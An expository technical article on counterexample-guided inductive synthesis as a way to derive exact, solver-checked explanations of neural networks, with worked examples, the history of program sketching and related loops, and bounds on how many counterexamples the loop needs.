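# Explaining neural networks with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

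## How a learner and a solver build an explanation together

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) finds a rule that holds on every input by alternating between guessing and checking. One program, the learner, proposes a candidate rule that fits a handful of examples. A second program, the checker, looks for a counterexample, which is an input on which the candidate fails. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the examples and proposes a new candidate. The search ends when the checker can show that no counterexample exists. Programming-language researchers developed the method in the 2000s to fill in missing pieces of computer programs. Others have since applied it to trained neural networks to produce a readable description of what the network already does.

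Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training sets the weights, often millions of them or more. Networks need explaining because a reader can learn almost nothing from the weights about which inputs lead to which outputs.

### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a very small network has ten inputs, x1 to x10, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). Its only hidden unit computes ReLU(2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The network outputs 1 when that value is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)" gives the same outputs, and most people would rather read it.

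A decision tree or a short program with an if-statement could do the same job. The tree would check x1, output 0 if x1 is 0, otherwise check x2, and so on. For networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, the natural choice is an automaton, a finite set of states with arrows showing which state follows on each symbol. All of these are global explanations because they describe the network on every input in a declared set called the domain. For the small network, the domain has 2^10 = 1,024 inputs.

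A local explanation covers one decision, or the region around one input. For example, the network outputs 1 for the input 1110000000 (the digits are x1 to x10 in order). As long as x1 and x2 stay at 1, the sum inside the ReLU is at least 1 whatever the other eight inputs are. The pair {x1, x2} is therefore a sufficient feature set for this decision; some authors call it an abductive explanation. For any input with x1 = 0, x1 alone is sufficient, because x2 + x3 − 2 cannot exceed 0. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general task as starting from one concrete input and relaxing the constraints on its features while the classification provably stays the same.

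A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a network, either locally or globally. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a local surrogate has to match the network only in a neighbourhood, while a global one has to match it everywhere and may smooth over regions where the network behaves differently. Adding rules or deepening a tree can usually make the match closer, but the surrogate eventually becomes too large for anyone to read.

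The usual measure of the match is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the explanation and the network give the same output. Some papers compute a loss instead, so in *ExplainReduce* (2025) lower fidelity is better, which the paper describes as a bit paradoxical. A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it covers. The formula "x1 and x2" agrees with the small network on 896 of the 1,024 inputs, or 87.5%. It agrees on all 512 inputs where x3 is 0, but on only half of the 256 inputs where x1 and x3 are both 1.

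The same thing happens with less artificial models. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a network with two layers of 50 units on a two-dimensional classification problem, picked 50 points close to its decision boundary and fitted a simple logistic surrogate around each. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood. It was about twice as large, 0.1094, close to the point being explained, where a local explanation most needs to be accurate. In a second experiment, on census data, two common ways of generating nearby inputs produced physically impossible people about 73% of the time, for instance with negative capital gains. A surrogate fitted to such inputs has partly learned the network's behaviour on cases that cannot occur.

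Fidelity is also a different thing from accuracy. If a network rejects good loan applicants, a faithful explanation has to reject them too.

### What a solver returns

An explanation that agrees with the network on a sample of inputs may still disagree with it on others. With ten true/false features, the network can be run on all 1,024 inputs, but with a hundred there are about 10^30, too many to run. Solvers make it possible to check the explanation without running every input. A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true/false variables and searches for values that make it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles arithmetic, so it can take a condition such as 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 > 0 directly.

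SMT-LIB (2026), the standard language for talking to SMT solvers, allows three replies to a query:

- *sat*: the solver has found values that satisfy the formula, and the user can ask to see them.
- *unsat*: the solver has established that no such values exist. Where the solver supports it, the user can ask for a proof.
- *unknown*: the search was inconclusive, perhaps because time or memory ran out, or because the solver's method is incomplete for that kind of formula.

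Ordinary testing never produces the second reply, *unsat*, which lets us prove statements about all inputs. To prove that every input has some property, we ask the solver for an input that lacks it, and *unsat* means there is none. For example, we can ask for an input to the small network with x1 = 0 and output 1. Such an input would need x2 + x3 > 2, but x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, so their sum is at most 2. The solver returns *unsat*, which proves that the output is 0 on all 512 inputs with x1 = 0. It does this by reasoning about the constraint, without trying each input.

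*Prophecy* (2025), a tool that extracts properties from trained classifiers, illustrates how the three solver replies are used. To prove that a network gives one label throughout a region, it checks, for each other label, whether the region contains an input on which that label scores higher. Each *sat* reply gives a counterexample, and if every reply is *unsat*, the claim holds. The tool cautiously treats a timeout as a failure, because it neither proves nor disproves the claim, and tries again on a smaller region. Timeouts become common as networks grow.

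### One hard question, two easier ones

Let N(x) be the network's output on input x, E(x) the output of a candidate explanation, D the domain, and L the candidate language, that is, the set of explanations the learner may propose. The problem is then to establish

∃ E ∈ L  ∀ x ∈ D :  E(x) = N(x)

or in words: there is an explanation E such that, for every x in the domain, E and the network agree. The form comes straight from program synthesis. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, writes the task of completing a partial program as ∃φ ∀σ Q(φ, σ), where φ is a way of filling the gaps, σ is an input, and Q requires the finished program to behave correctly on σ. Torlak, in *Program Synthesis*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the requirement may take the form of a reference implementation, an existing piece of code whose behaviour the new program has to reproduce. A trained network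 fits that role well. It is a reference implementation that runs fine and that nobody can read.

The statement is hard to solve because it combines two quantifiers, "there is" followed by "for all". A solver is good at finding one set of values that works, but here E must work for every possible x. Solar-Lezama notes that many methods for formulas of this shape do not scale to problems of realistic size and complexity. CEGIS avoids handling both quantifiers at once.

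The first search replaces "every x in D" with a short list S of examples. The learner needs an E in L with E(x) = N(x) for each x in S, so six examples give six conditions joined by "and". The second search keeps E fixed and looks for an x in D with E(x) ≠ N(x). Because E is now a known formula and only x is unknown, a solver can search for x directly. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) state in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* that the candidate is correct exactly when the negation of the requirement is unsatisfiable.

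The whole loop fits in seven lines.

```
1  S := empty list of examples
2  look for an E in L with E(x) = N(x) for every x in S
3  if there is none: stop; nothing in L explains N on D
4  ask the checker for an x in D with E(x) ≠ N(x)
5  if it returns such an x: add (x, N(x)) to S; go to line 2
6  if it proves that none exists: stop; return E
7  if it gives up: stop; return E, marked "unproved"
```

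Line 3 covers the case where no candidate fits the examples in S. No candidate can then fit the whole domain, so the loop can also prove that a candidate language is too poor for a given network. Line 2 leaves the search method open, and Torlak lists solvers, plain enumeration and random mutation of earlier candidates. The checker in line 4 is usually a solver too. Torlak also allows a test suite or a human user, but then line 6 no longer gives a proof. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the learner as making an educated guess that the verifier tries to extend to the entire domain. Whether the loop must stop depends mostly on L. If L has finitely many candidates, the loop must stop because each round removes at least one.

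### Ten inputs, seven queries

Here is a complete run on the small network. The candidate language contains the constants "false" and "true" and all formulas built from x1 to x10 with "and" and "or". The learner tries shorter formulas first. The third column shows how many of the 1,024 inputs each candidate gets wrong, which the loop never computes.

| Query | Candidate E | Inputs it gets wrong | Counterexample | Network's output there |
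|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | 384 | 1100000000 | 1 |
| 2 | true | 640 | 0000000000 | 0 |
| 3 | x1 | 128 | 1000000000 | 0 |
| 4 | x2 | 384 | 0100000000 | 0 |
| 5 | x1 and x2 | 128 | 1010000000 | 1 |
| 6 | (x1 and x2) or x3 | 256 | 0010000000 | 0 |
| 7 | x1 and (x2 or x3) | 0 | none exists | |

The example set S starts empty, so every formula fits, and the learner proposes the shortest one, the constant "false". The checker uses the solver to find an input where the network outputs 1, and the solver returns 1100000000, for which the sum is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The learner then proposes the constant "true", which fits that example but is wrong on the all-zero input. The next candidate, x1, fits both examples but is wrong on 1000000000, where the network outputs 0 because the sum, 2 − 2 = 0, is not above 0. The candidate after that, x2, fits all three examples but is wrong on 0100000000, which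 the solver returns next.

That leaves no single variable to try, since x3 to x10 are all 0 in the first example, where the network outputs 1. The learner moves up to two variables and finds "x1 and x2". The input 1010000000 refutes it, because x1 together with x3 also lifts the sum above 0. No other two-variable formula fits the examples, so the learner moves up to three variables. Exactly two of these formulas fit the five examples, "(x1 and x2) or x3" and "x1 and (x2 or x3)", and the learner tries the wrong one first. The sixth counterexample, 0010000000, rules it out and leaves the other.

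In the seventh query, the solver searches for an input on which "x1 and (x2 or x3)" differs from the network. There is none, and a person can follow the proof. If x1 is 0, the formula gives 0, and the sum is at most 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the network gives 0. If x1 is 1, the sum is x2 + x3, which is above 0 exactly when x2 or x3 is 1. These two cases cover all 1,024 inputs, and the 128 combinations of x4 to x10 need no separate checks because the proof doesn't use those variables.

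Inputs x4 to x10 need not add much work for the learner either. Torlak describes a standard shortcut in which a learner that enumerates formulas keeps only one of any two that give the same outputs on all current examples. In this run, x4 to x10 are 0 in every example, so each is equivalent to "false" on those examples, and the learner can skip every formula that contains them. If a later counterexample had set x7 to 1, the learner would have had to consider formulas with x7 again.

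### Why refuting inputs beat random ones

A counterexample always removes the current candidate, because the checker chose it to do so. It also removes every other candidate that makes the same mistake. For example, 1000000000 removes "x1", "x1 or x2", and "x1 or (x2 and x3)". A random input removes the current candidate only if the candidate is wrong on that input. For "x1 and x2", the chance is one in eight.

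In the run above, six counterexamples were enough to refute all six wrong candidates. Six random inputs would do the same only about 21% of the time, and it takes 28 to raise that chance above 95%. This gap is modest, but it widens as candidates improve. Another network might match the small one on every input except 1111111111, where it outputs 0. The formula "x1 and (x2 or x3)" would then have a fidelity of 99.9%, and a test on 500 random inputs would miss the exception about 61% of the time. A solver that finishes its query would return the exception, however rare it is.

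Counterexamples also tend to be informative. Among the six, four pairs differ in one feature and get different outputs; 1000000000 and 1100000000, for example, show that x2 matters when x1 is 1. Solar-Lezama's bounded observation hypothesis is a more general conjecture. It holds that for many problems a small set of inputs covers the common case and all the corner cases, and any candidate that works on those inputs works on every input. Solar-Lezama illustrates this with code that removes an element from a linked list, which can go wrong at the head, at the tail or in a list of length one, but hardly anywhere else. The claim is empirical, and Solar-Lezama acknowledges that one can construct problems that violate it.

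*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) measures how much counterexamples help when the learner is a language model. The model had to recover a hidden regular expression, a pattern that defines a set of strings, from strings labelled as inside or outside the set. A checker compared the model's guess with the hidden pattern exactly and returned strings on which the two disagreed. On the hardest group of simple patterns, with repetition nested four deep, the model succeeded in 3.2% of runs when it saw random labelled strings and in 23.8% when it saw counterexamples. When the model also reflected on its failed guesses and repaired them, the success rate rose to 38.1%. On the easiest patterns, all three methods scored 100%.

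Those figures somewhat overstate how much a plain counterexample helps, because each counterexample in the main experiment was a cluster, a compact expression standing for many strings that fail in the same way. In a separate comparison at nesting depth two, with reflection and repair switched on, clusters gave 85.7% success and individual strings 47.6%. A strong learner also needs well-chosen examples less, though it needs the final check just as much. At depth three, the full method raised the success rate of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from 19.0% to 76.2%, but raised that of GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting only from 75.0% to 85.7%.

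### What the final *unsat* establishes

The six examples do not determine the result by themselves. The formula "x1 and (x2 or x3 or x4)" also fits all six but fails on 1001000000, and the learner avoided it only by trying shorter formulas first. In *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*, Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2017) tested how often the loop's examples are enough to determine the answer. They gave CEGIS sets of comparisons among ten items (a before b, c before d) and asked for an ordering consistent with all of them. They then checked whether every ordering that fit the comparisons the loop had picked out would also fit the full set. This was not true for any of the 500 datasets. The orderings CEGIS returns are still correct, because the checker tests each candidate against the whole set before the loop stops.

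For the small network, the last check guarantees that the formula and the network agree on all 1,024 true/false inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover fractional inputs. For example, if x1 = 0.4, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, the unit computes 0.8 + 2 − 2 = 0.8, so the network outputs 1. Someone who rounds 0.4 down to 0 and uses the formula would expect 0.

It is also a proof about outputs only. The formula has a step that computes "x2 or x3", but the network has only one unit, which adds everything up, and no part of it does this. A second network might have two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and ReLU(x1 + x3 − 1), and output 1 when either is above 0. It agrees with the first on all 1,024 inputs. The loop would accept "x1 and (x2 or x3)" for both, since line 4 compares only outputs, though a solver may well use the weights to answer the query.

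Examining a network's internals does not necessarily reveal which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough for them to check every sub-network. Many sub-networks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of what its units represented. They also tested two step-by-step algorithms for XOR by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms got perfect scores at several locations in the network. Since these tests could not single out one algorithm even in a network this small, matching outputs cannot either. This hardly matters to a reader who wants to know which inputs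 lead to a rejected loan, but an engineer who plans to edit or remove a hidden unit needs to know what the unit does, and the formula doesn't show that.

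## Program sketching and the first counterexample loops, 1987 to 2013

Before solvers could refute a candidate, theorists studied learners that question a teacher. Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, gave a procedure called L* for identifying a hidden automaton with two kinds of question. In a membership question, the learner asks whether the hidden automaton accepts a given string. In an equivalence question, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it accepts exactly the same strings as the hidden one. If it doesn't, the teacher must provide a string on which the two differ. Researchers later used L* to extract automata from neural networks.

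Membership questions alone are not enough to identify the language. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, infinitely many regular languages (the sets of strings that automata can define) are consistent with any finite list of answers. Equivalence questions alone would be enough, since the learner could try every automaton in turn, but this might take a very long time. With both kinds of question, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

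*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) extended the same questions from automata to sets of any kind. The hidden set might be all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. If the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value", the teacher can answer with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks. The teacher may pick any counterexample, and a method is correct only if it works for every possible choice. This requirement suits solvers, because the user usually has little control over which satisfying values a solver returns.

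One of Angluin's methods can be applied to the ten-input network of the previous section. It learns formulas without negation, written as a list of alternatives, which for that network is "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)". The learner starts with "false" and asks an equivalence question. If the counterexample is 1111111111, the learner switches each 1 to 0 in turn, runs the network, and keeps the change if the output is still 1. After ten runs only x1 and x3 remain, so the next candidate is "x1 and x3". If the teacher refutes it with 1100000000, two more runs show that x1 and x2 are both needed, so the learner adds "x1 and x2" as the second alternative. The teacher then answers yes to the third equivalence question. The loop in the previous section needed seven such questions. The saving depends on knowing in advance that no negation is needed, and on having access to a network that takes little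 compute to run.

The learner gets much of its information from the counterexamples. Angluin proves that if the teacher only answers yes or no, some formulas with 40 variables and 21 alternatives take more than a million questions in the worst case. With counterexamples, 22 equivalence questions and 840 membership questions are always enough.

### From rewrite rules to holes

Program synthesis had a different tradition. In its classical form, as Alur, Bodik and colleagues describe in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2013), one proves that every input has an output meeting the specification, then extracts the program from the proof. Other systems transform the specification step by step with rewrite rules that preserve its meaning. Both methods produce a program that is correct by construction, so there are no incorrect candidates for a counterexample to refute.

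A drawback of rule-based systems is that somebody has to write the rules. StreamBit, an early sketching system for programs that manipulate streams of bits, relied on such rules. A programmer used it to implement the DES cipher in one afternoon, and the result was nearly as fast as the best public implementation. But *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) reports that only one of StreamBit's developers could write non-trivial sketches in it. The paper also notes that rule-based systems often miss valid programs, and that it may not be clear from the rules which programs a system can produce.

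Their replacement, a language called SKETCH, has no such rules. The programmer writes an ordinary program and leaves holes, marked `??`, where the details are hard to get right. Each hole stands for a constant, which can also determine which of two statements runs, how many times a loop runs, or what goes in a table entry. A second program, simple but slow, serves as the specification. The synthesizer can try any constants because a checker rejects the wrong ones.

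SKETCH accepts only finite programs, meaning those with inputs of bounded size that stop after a bounded number of steps. The compiler can unroll the loops of such a program and turn the whole thing into a function from bits to bits. Let P be the specification, with m input bits, and S the sketch, whose k hole bits the compiler treats as extra inputs. Completing the sketch then means solving

∃ c ∈ {0,1}^k  ∀ x ∈ {0,1}^m :  P(x) = S(x, c)

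This is a quantified Boolean formula with one alternation, meaning that it switches once from "there is" to "for all". It has the same shape as the explanation problem in the previous section, with the filling c in place of the explanation E. Such formulas are harder to solve than those a SAT solver handles, but easier than formulas with any number of alternations. Since c and x both range over finite sets, the synthesizer can in principle always fill the holes or show that no filling works.

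Solar-Lezama and colleagues split the problem between two SAT solvers. The first searches for hole values that work on the inputs collected so far, starting from one random input. The second holds those values fixed and searches for an input on which the sketch and the specification differ. In the first solver's formula, every input is a known constant, so most of the program simplifies away before the search begins.

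### Isolating the rightmost 0-bit

One of their examples takes a word of bits and marks its rightmost 0. For 10100111 the answer is 00001000. The specification is a loop that scans from the right and stops at the first 0. A faster version uses the fact that adding 1 turns a trailing run of 1s into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. A programmer who half remembers this trick can write the sketch

```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
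```

where `~` flips every bit and `&` keeps the bits that are 1 on both sides. The synthesizer fills the first hole with 0 and the second with 1, which gives `~x & (x + 1)`.

On four-bit words the problem is small enough to follow by hand. There are 16 inputs and 256 ways to fill the two holes. Here is one possible run, if the first input happens to be 0000:

| Inputs collected | Fillings that fit | Filling tried | Counterexample | Correct output | Sketch's output |
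|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 27 | 2 and 1 | 0001 | 0010 | 0000 |
| + 0001 | 9 | 4 and 1 | 0011 | 0100 | 0000 |
| + 0011 | 3 | 8 and 1 | 0111 | 1000 | 0000 |
| + 0111 | 1 | 0 and 1 | none exists | | |

Each counterexample removes two thirds of the remaining fillings, and four of the 16 inputs are enough to leave only the right one. The pattern continues for longer words. With 32 bits there are 2^64 fillings, and the 32 inputs 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on are enough to identify the right one. Solar-Lezama reports that the synthesizer solves the 32-bit version in less than a second. If the specification marks the rightmost 1 instead, the synthesizer fills the same sketch with different constants, and the result is equivalent to `~(x - 1) & x`.

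### The AES result

The main test was AES, the standard block cipher. Each regular round of AES substitutes bytes, moves them around and mixes them using fairly advanced algebra. Fast implementations combine these steps into table lookups, and the programmer normally has to work out a formula for the table entries. Solar-Lezama and colleagues instead left four tables as holes, each with 256 entries of 32 bits, so the synthesizer had to find 32,768 bits. It filled them correctly after 655 iterations. The paper reports a time of about an hour, but its totals of 791 seconds for the learner and 3,942 seconds for the checker add up to 79 minutes.

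The resulting code took 21.3 milliseconds to perform 50,000 encryptions. The hand-optimised version in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, took 19.7 milliseconds, and the specification took about 20 seconds.

AES needed so many iterations because one input reads at most 16 of the 1,024 table entries, so each counterexample fixes only a small part of the answer. Here it is next to some of the smaller benchmarks:

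| Task | Hole bits | Iterations | Learner (s) | Checker (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing polynomials, 15-bit | 90 | 4 | 0.85 | 97.93 |
| Counting 1-bits, 16-bit | 173 | 21 | 1,016.93 | 2.27 |
| Logarithm, 24-bit | 429 | 52 | 1,006.93 | 2.72 |
| Error-detecting code, 32-bit, 8 tables | 8,192 | 511 | 223.52 | 589.04 |
| AES round | 32,768 | 655 | 791 | 3,942 |

The number of iterations rises with the number of hole bits, but Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that it doesn't follow the size of the input space. The number of iterations also doesn't predict running time well. The task of counting 1-bits took only 21 iterations but 17 minutes, nearly all of it in the learner. In a separate set of runs on that task, they gave the synthesizer the hint that the first shift is by one place and every later shift is a multiple of the one before, which cut the time from 1,594 seconds to 22.

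The program for counting 1-bits was correct, though it shifts by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places where the textbook version shifts by 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another sketch produced Karatsuba's method for multiplying large numbers, but the checker covered only sizes up to 12 bits. The method works at every size, but the programmer has to show that separately.

The loop also worked for multithreaded programs. For these programs, Solar-Lezama explains in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, the checker returns a trace, an order of events that leads to failure. Each trace is specific to one candidate, so the synthesizer has to extract the harmful ordering from it before it can rule out other candidates with the same fault.

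### Counterexamples that turn out to be false

Hardware and software verification already had its own counterexample loop. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues used one in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* to check designs with far too many states to examine individually. Their method, usually shortened to CEGAR, merges states into groups and checks the much smaller model that results. This model allows everything the real design can do, and usually more, so any property that holds in the model also holds in the design. If a property fails in the model, the merging may have caused the failure.

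Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into one state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, "go" can now follow "go", and the small model contains a run in which the light never turns red again. The real light has no such run, so the counterexample is spurious. The method checks a counterexample by trying to replay the run in the original design. If the replay fails, the method splits a merged state so that the run disappears. If the replay succeeds, the method has found a real error and stops.

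They used this on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches and 10,000 lines of code, which two existing versions of the model checker could not handle. After three refinements the new program found a subtle error.

In CEGIS, by contrast, a counterexample is always real, because the checker compares the candidate with the specification itself. CEGIS responds by changing the candidate, whereas CEGAR changes the model of the system. The two loops are still related, because choosing how to group the states in CEGAR is also a small synthesis problem, as Alur and colleagues point out. The difference matters again for neural networks, because a checker that replaces a network with a rougher approximation can return spurious counterexamples, and someone has to run the real network on each one to see whether it is real.

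### Components and grammars

By 2010 the loop was being used on existing programs that nobody could read. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) synthesised short programs without loops from a library of components, such as addition or bitwise "and". They applied the method to malware whose writers had deliberately obscured the code. The obscured program still runs, so it can act as an oracle, which returns the right output for any input. The synthesiser then looks for a cleaner program that does the same.

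In lecture slides, Seshia, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of a program that switches off the rightmost run of 1s in a binary number, so that 10110 becomes 10000. The plain version has two loops. The short version subtracts 1 (10101), combines the result with the input by "or" (10111), adds 1 (11000) and combines that with the input by "and" (10000). An SMT solver finds such programs by choosing the order of the components and which outputs feed which inputs.

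The method chooses its examples by finding what slides from Purdue University call distinguishing inputs. After finding one program that fits the examples, the solver searches for another that also fits, together with an input on which the two disagree. Running the oracle on that input eliminates at least one of them. When the solver can't find such a program and input, all programs that still fit the examples behave identically. The method suits black boxes because the solver never needs a formula for the oracle. But the surviving program is certain to be correct only if the components can express the target, which a separate validation step has to check.

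By this time many groups had tools of this general kind, each with its own input format. Alur and colleagues proposed a common problem statement, syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS). A problem consists of

- a background theory T, for instance arithmetic on integers with addition and comparison;
- a function symbol f, the unknown, with the types of its inputs and output;
- a formula φ that says what f has to satisfy for all inputs;
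- a set L of allowed expressions, usually given by a grammar.

The task is to find an expression e in L such that φ becomes valid in T when e replaces f.

Because the grammar is part of the problem, whether a solution exists depends on both the requirement and the grammar, and a search that fails with one grammar may succeed with another. For example, the requirement that f(x, y) = f(y, x) and f(x, y) ≥ x has no solution if the grammar allows only sums of variables and constants. Symmetry forces the form a·x + a·y + c. Unless a is 0, some value of y makes this less than x, and if a is 0, no constant c is at least as large as every x. If the grammar also allows if-then-else, "if x ≥ y then x else y" meets the requirement.

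A common format let Alur and colleagues compare enumeration, an SMT solver and random mutation as learners inside the same loop. The mutating learner favoured candidates that failed on fewer examples. On 57 bit-manipulation problems the enumerator did best, and the solver-based learner failed to finish 29 of them within five minutes. I would not read too much into this ranking of prototypes, because none of the grammars required the learner to discover unusual constants, which favours enumeration, and the more carefully tuned SKETCH solved all but 11 of the same problems. On finding an element in a sorted list, SKETCH handled lists of up to seven elements, while the three prototypes handled up to four. Running time also depended on the grammar, even when two grammars described the same functions.

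### When the specification is a trained network

In SKETCH, the specification was readable but slow, and the synthesizer produced a fast program. When the specification is a trained network, it already runs quickly enough but is hard to read, so the synthesizer searches for a readable program instead.

More than one function can often meet a written requirement. The one about f(x, y) above accepts both the maximum of x and y and the maximum plus 5. A network allows only one function, because it gives a definite output on every input, including inputs unlike its training data. A programmer who writes a sketch also has good reason to think that some filling works, and treats a failure as a bug in the sketch. There is no comparable reason to expect a short formula to match a network exactly, so failure is an ordinary result. The user then has to allow longer explanations, declare a smaller domain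 or accept fidelity below 100%.

Explaining a network also shifts the difficulty from the learner to the checker. For the SyGuS benchmarks, Alur and colleagues say that the difficulty always came from the number of possible functions and never from checking a candidate. With a network, the learner's task stays much the same, because it sees only outputs on particular inputs, but a checker that is a solver has to reason about every weight. Even on the polynomial benchmark, which used 15-bit numbers, four iterations took the learner under a second and the checker 98 seconds. The checker was slow because addition and multiplication, which make up most of a network's computation, are hard for SAT solvers.

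Running the network, however, takes little compute, so membership questions are easy to answer. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) similarly observes that, in a related loop for finding properties of programs, executing the program is often a better source of examples than calling a solver. Angluin had already described a substitute for equivalence questions that uses only membership questions. The learner draws random inputs and compares the hypothesis with the target on each. A disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the hypothesis. With enough draws in each round, the accepted hypothesis is, with high probability, wrong on only a small share of inputs drawn in the same way. Angluin suggested this for learning from human experts, who can classify a case but can't reliably judge a whole theory.

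## When the loop ends and how many counterexamples it needs

In the mid-2010s several groups worked out when the loop has to end, either with a proven explanation or with the finding that no candidate fits. *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis* (Löding, Madhusudan and Neider, 2015) gives a general argument that needs only two assumptions. The learner proposes only candidates that fit every example so far, and the checker returns a real counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong.

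Suppose the learner proposes E and the checker returns an input x with E(x) ≠ N(x). The pair (x, N(x)) joins the list of examples, so every later candidate must give N(x) on x. Since E doesn't, the learner can never again propose E or any other formula that computes the same function. A correct explanation fits every pair the checker could add, so the loop never discards one. If the language has m candidates, the loop therefore stops after at most m counterexamples.

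A finite domain has the same effect, even if the language is infinite. Once an input is on the list, every later candidate agrees with the network there, so no input can serve as a counterexample twice. For the ten-input network of the first section, this limits the loop to 1,024 counterexamples.

Such limits are usually far too high to predict how many rounds the loop will take. The AES sketch had 2^32,768 possible fillings, and the synthesizer needed 655 rounds. Some learners guarantee a much lower limit. *Learning Frameworks for Program Synthesis* (Saha, 2019) describes Sorcar, a learner that looks for a conjunction ("a and b and c") over a fixed set of conditions. With 50 conditions there are about 10^15 conjunctions, but Sorcar finds one that works within 100 rounds, if one exists. These limits, like the 655, count rounds and not running time.

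### Infinite candidate languages

Suppose a network takes one whole number and outputs 1 when it is 0 or more. The candidate language contains all intervals of whole numbers, including those with no upper or lower end, so it contains the right answer, "0 or more". Suppose also that the learner always proposes the narrowest interval containing every example with output 1. It might start with "0 to 0", move to "0 to 7" when the checker returns 7, then to "0 to 12", and so on. Each proposal has a finite upper end, so each is wrong, and the loop never stops. The learner never repeats an interval, as the argument above requires, but there are infinitely many wrong ones to try.

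Löding and colleagues restore termination with an "Occam learner", which always proposes a smallest candidate that fits the examples. Size can be any ranking, with ties allowed, in which only finitely many candidates rank at or below any given one. To see why the loop ends, let E* be any correct explanation. E* fits every example, so the learner never proposes anything larger. Only finitely many candidates are no larger than E*, and the learner never repeats one that the checker has refuted, so it must eventually propose a correct explanation. This explanation is also a smallest correct one in the language.

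Löding and colleagues put the whole number line first and rank all other intervals by the largest absolute value among their finite ends, smallest first. On the network above, the learner first proposes the whole line, and a negative number refutes it. The next candidates are "only 0" and "0 or more", so the loop ends after at most two counterexamples.

They point out that the proof works for any ranking with the finiteness property, not only a ranking by simplicity. Ranking by simplicity is still useful to a reader who wants an explanation, because the result is then a shortest exact explanation in the language.

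Numerical constants can break the finiteness property. If a constant counts as one symbol, then "x ≥ 0", "x ≥ 1/2" and "x ≥ 1/4" all have the same length, and infinitely many formulas tie for shortest. When the true threshold is 0, a learner could try 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... forever if the checker keeps returning inputs slightly above 0. Counting each constant's digits toward the formula's length solves this.

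Löding and colleagues also found a method that makes better use of the counterexamples. Suppose the true interval is 3 to 7. The learner first proposes the empty interval, so the checker must return a number inside the true interval, say 5. The learner then proposes the widest interval that contains 5 and excludes every later counterexample. It starts with all whole numbers, and if the checker returns 20, it proposes "19 or less". Each further counterexample moves one end closer to 5, and only finitely many whole numbers lie in between, so the loop must end. The method also works for several inputs at once, with rules such as "age from 30 to 45 and income at most 40,000".

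### A threshold with a thousand possible values

A loop that is guaranteed to stop can still need many counterexamples. Suppose the rule is "x is at least t", where x and t are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the network's true threshold is 1,000. A learner that tries the lowest t first starts with t = 1, which is wrong on every input from 1 to 999. If the checker always returns the smallest input the rule gets wrong, each counterexample rules out only one threshold, and the loop needs 999 of them. If the checker returns 999 in the first round, one counterexample is enough, because the network outputs 0 there and this rules out every threshold up to 999. A checker that picks at random among the wrong inputs needs about 7.5 counterexamples on average.

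A learner that proposes the middle of the remaining range depends much less on luck. It starts with 500, and the least helpful counterexample, 500 itself, leaves 501 to 1,000. If every later counterexample is also the least helpful one, the next proposals are 750, 875, 938, 969, 985, 993, 997 and 999. After nine counterexamples only 1,000 remains, and the tenth query confirms it. Ten queries are enough for any other true threshold.

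No learner can guarantee fewer. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) shows that any learner needs, in the worst case, at least one more query than the language's Littlestone dimension. The dimension comes from a tree of questions, each asking for the network's output on one input, in which the next question depends on the last answer. It is the greatest depth d at which each of the 2^d sequences of answers fits some candidate. Nine levels give 512 sequences, which a thousand thresholds can cover. Ten levels would need 1,024 thresholds, so the dimension is 9 and the worst case takes at least ten queries.

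Some languages have no middle candidate whose refutation would rule out about half of the others. Suppose the network outputs 1 on exactly one of 1,000 inputs, and the candidates are "x = 1", "x = 2" and so on. The checker can refute "x = 1" by returning the input 1, which removes only that candidate, so the worst case is again 999 counterexamples. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, point out that random counterexamples do far better here. A wrong candidate differs from the network on only two inputs, the one it names and the correct one, so each round has an even chance of revealing the answer.

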